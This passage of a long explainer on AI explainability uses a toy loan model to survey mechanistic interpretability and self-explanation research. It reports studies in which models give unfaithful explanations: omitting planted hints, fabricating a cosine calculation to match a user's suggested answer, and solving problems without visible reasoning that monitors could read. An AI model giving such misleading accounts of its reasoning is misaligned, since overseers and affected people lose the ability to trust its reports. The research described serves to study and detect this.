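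The refused applicant has a subtotal of 0. A second applicant, with a steady income but no clean record and a short stay, has a subtotal of 1.0 and is also refused. If we rerun the program for the first applicant with the second's subtotal, the total is 2.6 and the program approves. The algorithm also approves when the second applicant's "yes" replaces the first's "no". The program and the algorithm agree on all 64 such swaps possible with eight kinds of applicant.

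A wrong claim can fail the test. Suppose someone claims that the subtotal represents steady income alone. An approved applicant has a clean record, no steady income and a long stay, and we replace their subtotal with that of someone with three "no" answers. Neither person has a steady income, so if the claim were right, the swap would change nothing. But the total falls to 1.6 and the program refuses the applicant.

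In a trained network, researchers usually have to re-express the activations before they can find anything like the subtotal. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results, but no grouping of the network's individual units corresponded to it. The algorithm matched after researchers rotated the activations, so that combinations of units took the place of single units. A program can search for a suitable map and score it by the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

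### Many explanations for one network

Passing these tests would mean less if many conflicting explanations also passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes".

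Researchers first listed every circuit in a network that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest, and found 85. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Next, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that matched them under interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

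The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail a completeness test, because a circuit can reproduce the outputs on its own even if the full network doesn't rely on it. That objection doesn't apply to the 159 matches, which came from interventions on the network's internal states. Méloux and colleagues also could not settle the matter by preferring the simplest explanation. They concede that large language models might behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why.

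### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

The problem gets worse if researchers can use any map they like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some setting of each layer can produce any given output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's result, and produce activations that lead to it, so the match shows what the map can compute but almost nothing about the network.

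This also happens in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like those about Mary and John. With a complex map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for choosing the name to models whose weights were still random. They also matched it, though not perfectly, to small trained models that had never learned the task.

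### Narrowing the choice

One reply is to restrict the maps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, which is how a real explanation should behave. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do not always do so, and researchers disagree about how often large models store information nonlinearly.

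Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined how the language model Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying the one, which is "yes" for 27 + 64 and "no" for 18 + 11. Replacing the first sum's "yes" with the second sum's "no" should change the first answer from 91 to 81. They found a linear map that often made the model do this.

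But when they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map had apparently joined two unrelated directions. Activations differ along one depending on whether a sum needs a carry, and pushing them along the other changes the tens digit. An experimenter can therefore use the map to control the answer, but through a connection the model doesn't seem to use when it adds. The small drop is not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated, as GPT-2's backup heads did. Still, the swaps alone would have made the mechanism look much better supported than it was.

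The same method also found a "feature" in another model that made verbs plural after feminine subjects, as in "the woman next to the counter are", a rule that no competent model of English follows.

Another reply is to prefer explanations that predict new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a complex map on names they had not used to fit it, the match no longer held. Geiger and colleagues also want prediction to guide the choice, even if the chosen explanation is somewhat less accurate. Suppose a network judges pairs of shapes correctly except for one unusual pair. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network perfectly, but a simpler one without the exception may predict more, and it lets us describe the odd result as a mistake. This reply seems the strongest, provided that the new cases really differ from those used to find the explanation.

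Some philosophers question whether there should be a single explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare networks to living things, which biologists study as organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one. As a simple example, the toy lender's subtotal can be read as "at least one of the two advantages" or as "the number of advantages". Both readings pass the swap test, and they don't conflict because the second is just more detailed.

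This removes some of the apparent conflicts, but not the ones that Méloux and colleagues found, because they had fixed both the behaviour to be explained and the kind of simplification in advance. Two accounts that place different logic gates in the same unit conflict at the same level.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

A good explanation should also make a model easier to check. The lender's model, for example, approves anyone with at least fifteen "yes" answers out of thirty. An inspector who knows nothing about the model has to test more than a billion combinations of answers to be certain that it follows this rule, but one who knows that it simply adds up the answers only has to check 31 totals.

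Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a standard. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had learned to attend much more to larger numbers and to copy the number it attended to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. Each strategy proves that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Three of them gave these averages:

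| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tests every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| How the model's main paths combine | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Much more of the account above | 70.2% | 2 million |

Proofs that drew on more understanding of the models were far shorter but gave weaker guarantees, because the explanation was not exactly true of the models. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using the method to grade any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

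The main obstacle is small, unexplained irregularities. Suppose the thirty-input lender's weights are only roughly equal, each between 0.95 and 1.05, and its threshold is 14.5. The irregularities will nearly always cancel out, but a proof that uses only those limits must cover the worst case, in which fifteen "yes" answers add up to as little as 14.25 and fourteen to as much as 14.7. The proof therefore can't guarantee the right decision for combinations with fourteen or fifteen "yes" answers, which are 28% of the total. In a network with many layers, such worst-case errors can multiply until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues had this problem with a network of just one layer.

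### Coverage and usefulness

These results don't measure how much of a large model researchers can explain, because the 87% for GPT-2 is a share of one behaviour in one small model. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a rare estimate for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how its features led to its replies and reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they had explained only part of what the model was doing.

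The 2026 evidence suggests that gaps remain but does not give a percentage. *Parasite Features* casts doubt on a plausible mechanism for how Llama does two-digit addition, a tiny part of what the model can do. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field's future but write that "our understanding remains primitive".

If full coverage is out of reach, one could judge explanations by their usefulness alone. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches the network's one real structure. Méloux and colleagues note that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues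 at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, towards work they could test on practical problems.

This is a sensible way to choose research projects, but usefulness for one purpose is weak evidence of usefulness for another. The false carrying feature is useful for changing the tens digit of Llama's answers but would mislead someone who wanted to know when Llama will add wrongly. Similarly, a lender might delete a direction that tracks applicants' sex and find that its decisions become more equal. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the network has stopped using sex, since other parts may carry the same information and affect applicants unlike those the lender tested.

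## Explanation in the model's own words

Finding a mechanism takes expertise, time and access to a network's internals. Asking a language model why it gave an answer is much easier, since anyone can do it and get a fluent reply. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this text looks even more like a record of how they reached the answer.

### Reports and written reasoning

Suppose the lender gives the applicant's file to a language model, which refuses the loan. If the applicant then asks why, the model might write, "You have no steady income and a short stay." Like a SHAP value, this explanation is produced after the refusal and cannot have contributed to it, but here the model itself produces the explanation.

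A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can contribute to that answer because it becomes part of the model's input. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, but it can also ignore what it has written.

A report is faithful if what it says about the origin of the answer is true. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test for written reasoning that also works for reports. Researchers change the factors that the text presents as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the text implies. For example, if a report attributes a refusal to the lack of a steady income and a long stay, but the model still refuses after the lender adds both to the file, the report was wrong.

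Written reasoning has to meet a further condition, because it is supposed to have helped produce the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) require the steps to be sound, the answer to depend on them, and the text to disclose all the relevant causes, though not every internal operation. Reasoning can therefore affect the answer and still be unfaithful. For example, the model might rely on its written calculation of the applicant's monthly budget and also on the applicant's name, which it never mentions.

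### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's report of how it did a sum with the mechanism that produced the answer. They traced the features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get about 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and together the two paths give 95.

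When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and nothing made the explanation match the method. Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it, so the schoolbook account would be wrong about them too.

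The tracing relies on an approximate copy of the network, so it can't rule out another process that carries digits. But the final-digit path does affect what the model writes. The model used the same path to work out a year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

A model's false report that it added by carrying would pass the test of changing the decisive factors. If someone changes the digits, the model's answer changes just as it would if the model had carried, because both methods give the correct sum. Such tests check the decision rule, not the computing procedure. A refused applicant may need only the rule, but an engineer who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong needs the procedure.

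### Planted hints

Tracing is too laborious for most answers, so researchers often add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. For example, a lender could take an application that the model approves and add a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. If the model now refuses and gives the short stay as its reason, its explanation has left out the note that changed the decision.

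Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the written reasoning contained arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

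In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that, unlike those, had been specially trained in reasoning. They gave the models hints, such as a statement of the supposed answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The prompt said that the user had worked it out and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine. It worked backwards from the 4 and presented 0.8 as a cosine it had calculated. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning led to that answer instead. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, changing the suggestion did not change the result.

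In a larger study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models questions with misleading hints. The study examined the reasoning separately from the answer that the user sees, in the 10,506 cases where the models followed the hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. Neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint in 11.8% of them. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A lender that shows applicants only the final answer could therefore be withholding the more faithful part of the text.

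Young's results look much better than Chen's, but the two studies used different models and hints, so the difference doesn't show that written reasoning has become more faithful. In another 2026 experiment, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, models mentioned a hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. That rate covers hints that could have influenced the answer, whether or not they did. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them made no significant difference. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models confirmed having noticed the hint 99.4% of the time, but the hint was presumably still in the conversation, so they could have found it there when asked.

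*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint makes reasoning incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful, since any short text has to omit most of what happens in a network. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts counted as faithful by other measures. With a larger budget for generating text, the models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help an applicant whose explanation omits the manager's note. An omission matters when the missing factor changed the decision, and in most hint tests researchers select cases where the hint changed the model's answer.

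### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests are also becoming less informative because newer models follow hints less often. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends the tests but quotes Anthropic's observation that in some settings Claude Opus 4 used the hints "essentially not at all".

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how far an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw the answer and had to predict the first model's answer about a similar person, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

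(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it makes no difference on average, and negative if it makes the predictions worse.

The researchers used similar people who differed in at most two features. In the running example, six other rows differ from the applicant's row in one or two answers. A predictor given only the refusal might guess "refuse" for all six and get three right. If it is also given the explanation "no steady income and a short stay", and so predicts approval for everyone with a steady income or a long stay, it gets four right. The explanation then scores (4/6 − 3/6) / (1 − 3/6) = 1/3. If the explanation adds that nobody gets a loan without a clean record, the predictor gets all six right and the score is 1. Both explanations are true, so the score depends on how informative an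 explanation is as well as how faithful it is.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The best corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes. The average score across models was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

The explanations could also mislead. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so its stated principle had not decided the first case.

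### Privileged access

A model might explain itself better than an outsider could because it has information about its own workings that its behaviour does not reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this the privileged access hypothesis.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the outside model was stronger. Part of the advantage could come from a model having access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had a 1.7-point advantage.

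Training can produce a similar advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to predict, among other things, how altering a network's activations would change its output. Models did this more accurately for their own network than for others.

Other experiments found no advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that the similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage in that experiment. In another experiment, models estimated their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word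 choice is. They did no better than when they estimated it for other models.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes what the positive results on internal activations mean. A model is built to work with its own internal representations, while an outside model has to learn to translate them. The first model's advantage would then come from its architecture and would not show introspection in the psychological sense. This matters for claims about the nature of language models, but less for a lender, who only needs to know whether the explanation is accurate.

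For that purpose, the advantage measured so far is small. It was also measured against an outsider who sees only one answer, whereas a lender can change the file and run the model again.

People also lack full access to the causes of their choices. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes. In one, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. This closely resembles Turpin's multiple-choice experiment. Even in people, then, a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence of access to the causes, and researchers can't check it by rerunning the same decision with one detail changed, as they can with a model.

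### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Barez and colleagues found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models. They argue that this is a mistake unless someone verifies the text by other means. A chain of thought presents a single sequence of steps, so it can describe at most part of what happened in a network that processes information along many paths at once.

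The model may not depend on the steps it writes, either. In one example, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. In another, the model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction, so someone who followed the written steps literally would get a different answer than the model did.

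Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model's own explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might reach a diagnosis by matching the patient's case to similar ones, but defend it with textbook medicine that a doctor can check. The explanation may justify the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why the model gave it.

A better reply is that the text must contain real working when the model cannot solve the problem without writing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers chose mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts and supplied clues to the answers, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation that the model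 could not do without writing it down.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, the researchers found only three in which the text plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. A separate model that read the reasoning but not the clue detected 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) similarly found that models mentioned hints given as equations far more often than hints given as bare answers.

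METR's standard is deliberately relaxed. Reasoning that attributes the clue's calculation to a dream would meet it, because the calculation is visible even though its stated source is false. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues. The result supports using written reasoning as evidence of what a model worked out, but not trusting its account of where the information came from.

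The text may also fail to reveal what a reader is looking for even when the model has to write it to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures in cases where the model demonstrably needed the reasoning. The lender's model might have to write out a long repayment calculation but be able to respond to an applicant's name without writing anything. An auditor looking for discrimination would then find pages of genuine arithmetic and nothing about the name.

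The range of problems that require writing is also shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, so it will probably keep growing as models improve. A capable model can make a decision that depends on three yes/no answers without writing anything, so METR's result gives the refused applicant little reason to trust the reasoning that accompanies the decision.

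## What an explanation tells the person who receives it

Before reading any explanation, the refused applicant already knows that the model refused them. An explanation is informative only if it adds to that.

In the running example, the three yes/no inputs give eight kinds of applicant, and a model can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The refusal eliminates the 128 rules that would have approved this applicant. If the lender truthfully adds that a steady income would have led to approval, this explanation eliminates half of the remaining 128.

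### Before and after the explanation

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend this idea to models with numerical inputs, where there are infinitely many possibilities. They start with a class F, which contains every model the recipient considers possible. Let f be the actual model, x₀ the applicant's data and E the explanation. They then compare two sets:

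F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

F_predict is the set of models that fit the output, and F_explain is the subset that also fits the explanation. If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial, even if it is perfectly faithful, as in "The model refused you because it refused you."

An explanation can rule out some models and still be useless. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is nearly always zero, because the output is constant within each leaf. Telling an applicant who earns €30,000 that the gradient is zero rules out the trees that split at exactly €30,000. But for each of those trees, one that splits a cent away is still possible and treats practically everyone the same way as the tree that was ruled out.

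Günther and colleagues therefore look at predictions for other people. An explanation is informative if F_explain has a positive probability of allowing fewer combinations of outputs than F_predict for a large enough random sample of people. After an uninformative explanation, every combination that was possible before is still possible.

### Complex models and simple ones

Several popular explanation methods have been proved to be uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complex, and to become informative once the recipient knows a limit on its complexity.

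| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP values | any decision tree | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | any decision tree | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any decision tree or differentiable function | a limit on the tree's depth |

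Anchors with 100% precision and counterfactuals known to be the nearest are informative even for complex models. A perfect anchor guarantees the output throughout a region, and a nearest counterfactual guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the applicant's result. In practice, most programs search for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest.

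The proof for gradients is short. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant who earns €30,000 that their score would rise by one point per €1,000 of extra income. The scores of a thousand other people could still follow a quite different function g, which gives the same score at €30,000 but falls as income rises. Almost certainly, none of the thousand earns exactly €30,000, so there is a small gap around that figure with nobody in it. We can construct a function that equals the lender's model very close to €30,000, equals g outside the gap, and joins the two smoothly in between. This function fits the explanation and gives all thousand people the same scores as g, so the explanation hasn't ruled out any of those scores.

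The trick works only if the slope can change very quickly inside the gap. Suppose the applicant also knows that the slope, in points per €1,000, changes by at most 0.1 for every €1,000 of income. The slope then stays positive up to €40,000, and an extra €5,000 of income adds at least 3.75 points.

SHAP values depend on much more of the model than a gradient does, but a similar trick works for them. They depend on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A sufficiently deep tree can put each person in a sample in a tiny leaf that contains no such people, so it can produce any outputs for the sample without changing the SHAP values. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided they don't overlap).

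These negative results set a demanding standard because they concern only what the recipient can conclude with certainty. An applicant could reasonably assume that lenders don't use models with one-cent spikes, but Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to later research. The positive results, however, set a low standard. Suppose the larger lender with the 4,000-branch tree discloses that its depth is at most 12, which allows up to 4,096 leaves. A counterfactual would then provably meet the definition of informative just by using up one of those leaves, which would hardly satisfy an applicant.

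### A lender that ignores the repayment record

An explanation can also rule out many models but not the one the recipient is worried about. For example, a rival lender that ignores the repayment record and approves anyone with a steady income or a long stay would refuse the same applicant.

| | Original lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | No steady income and a short stay | No steady income and a short stay |
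| Changes that would bring approval | A steady income, or a long stay | A steady income, or a long stay |
| SHAP value for clean record | +5/24 | 0 |
| SHAP value for no steady income | −7/24 | −3/8 |
| SHAP value for short stay | −7/24 | −3/8 |

The sufficient reason and the counterfactuals are the same for both lenders, so the applicant can't tell from them whether years of paying on time count for anything. Together they do reduce the 128 rules that fit the refusal to 16, but both lenders' rules are among the 16.

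The SHAP values distinguish the lenders and even identify each one's rule completely. Among the 128 rules that refuse this applicant, only the original lender's gives the clean record a score as high as 5/24, and a similar calculation singles out the rival's. But few applicants could work this out from three fractions, and they would also need to know that the lender had used all eight combinations, equally weighted, as the background. If each lender used its own approved combinations instead, both would report the same values, with 0 for the record and −1/2 for each of the other inputs.

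### Whether people can predict the model

Günther and colleagues' definition does not depend on whether anyone can extract the information. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output on new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, people predict the output for an altered version of a case they have already seen explained. Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual simulation to test language models' explanations.

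Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how one network would classify film reviews and whether another would classify people's incomes as above or below $50,000. They first studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the forward tests, the test cases were different from the explained ones, so an explanation could not give away the answer.

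Only two of the five types of explanation produced a statistically significant improvement in any comparison. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71% for all students, but by only 1 point on the film reviews. Prototype explanations raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points. The margins of error on the two significant estimates are almost as large as the estimates. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so about one would have looked significant by chance even if no method had worked. The students' ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped. They rated a combination of four methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

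Even a complete explanation can have surprising effects. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that adds up weighted features. Some people saw the weights, which determine the model's price for any apartment, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

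In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But they did not follow its advice more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the error less than those who could not.

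A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload caused the difference. If so, a person can understand how a model calculates and still fail to notice that it should not be used in a particular case.

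Because experiments with people are expensive, researchers increasingly use language models to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can predict correctly without using the explanation, so their success need not show that it would help a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models before and after they see the explanation. Such a comparison with people seems necessary before anyone relies on tests with language models alone.

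### Trust without information

People can also trust a decision more after an explanation that gives them no way to judge it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) reports the results on a seven-point scale:

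| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The ruling was imaginary, so participants could not check whether the explanation was faithful. The extra trust seems to have come mainly from feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Fewer appeals are an improvement only if the people who decide not to appeal would have lost, and the reported results don't show whether explanations discouraged weak appeals more than strong ones.

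Human courts show a similar pattern. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports that, among 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, those who felt the court had treated them fairly trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. This finding is a correlation. The outcome itself also matters. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether participants considered an AI's decision fair and trusted the system.

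Other experiments also found that explanations increase trust, but gave little evidence that people trust the systems that deserve it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations raised total trust scores whether they came as rules, pictures or text. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people more readily accepted even a deliberately less accurate system if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, though the study was small and relied on self-reported trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

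Explanations can still help people judge individual answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people problems together with a language model's answers. Those who could not solve a problem themselves judged the answer much more accurately when they also saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, than when they saw only the solution. Measuring only how much people trust the answers would miss this benefit, because the aim is for them to trust correct answers and doubt wrong ones.

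### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

An applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs more than an understanding of the model. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone who seeks recourse treats the decision as correct, while someone who contests it argues that it was wrong.

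They judge decisions by the lender's own aims. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe beforehand. It is epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true data imply a chance of repayment above the lender's cutoff, but the model put it below.

Common explanations don't establish either kind of error. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an almost identical person would get the loan, and the two should be treated alike. Then one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Even if it is, that shows only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. The refusal could still be correct, since most models are wrong somewhere.

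Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would be strong enough:

- Disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. The chance that a model picked at random is wrong about this applicant is therefore at least 30%.
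- Incorrect data. If correcting a mistake in the applicant's file turns the refusal into an approval, the lender has no reason to keep its decision.
- Evidence that the model never considered. An applicant might have a signed contract for a job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

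To find errors in their data, applicants would need to see what the lender recorded and be able to run the model on a limited number of other inputs. This access would also let them tell the original lender from its rival, which they could not do from the sufficient reason and the counterfactuals. A single query with a steady income, a short stay and no clean record would be enough, because the original lender would refuse that application and the rival would approve it.

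Counterfactuals can still help here by showing whether an error in the file affected the decision. But an applicant whose steady income the lender overlooked also needs payslips to prove it, which an explanation of the model cannot supply.

Lenders could object that training many models is expensive, that letting people query a model could expose trade secrets, and that somebody has to review the extra evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the right to contest a decision would mean little, and that if a lender can't support that right, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. They say the GDPR arguably gives people access to such evidence already, but their reading goes further than the court rulings so far.

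### When the explainer has other interests

The lender usually writes the explanation, and if the applicant complains, it has reason to prefer one that makes its decision hard to attack. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with cooperative settings. A developer debugging a model, for example, wants the most revealing explanation available.

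The lender can do this without lying, because the same decision has many valid explanations. The rival lender, for example, could use its approved applicants as the background for SHAP. Its scores would then be correctly calculated and identical to those of a lender that does check repayment records.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that outside examiners can solve this problem. An examiner who sees only decisions and explanations can at best check whether the two are consistent. An examiner who can run the model would do better to test its decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency requirements when interests conflict, and that anyone who wants to leave the lender no discretion would have to forbid opaque models.

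This argument goes too far for some purposes. An applicant who is told that a steady income would bring approval can act on that, whatever the lender's motives, as long as the statement is true and the lender honours it. The argument is much stronger when someone uses the lender's explanation to check whether the lender has done anything wrong.

### Adding facts about the model

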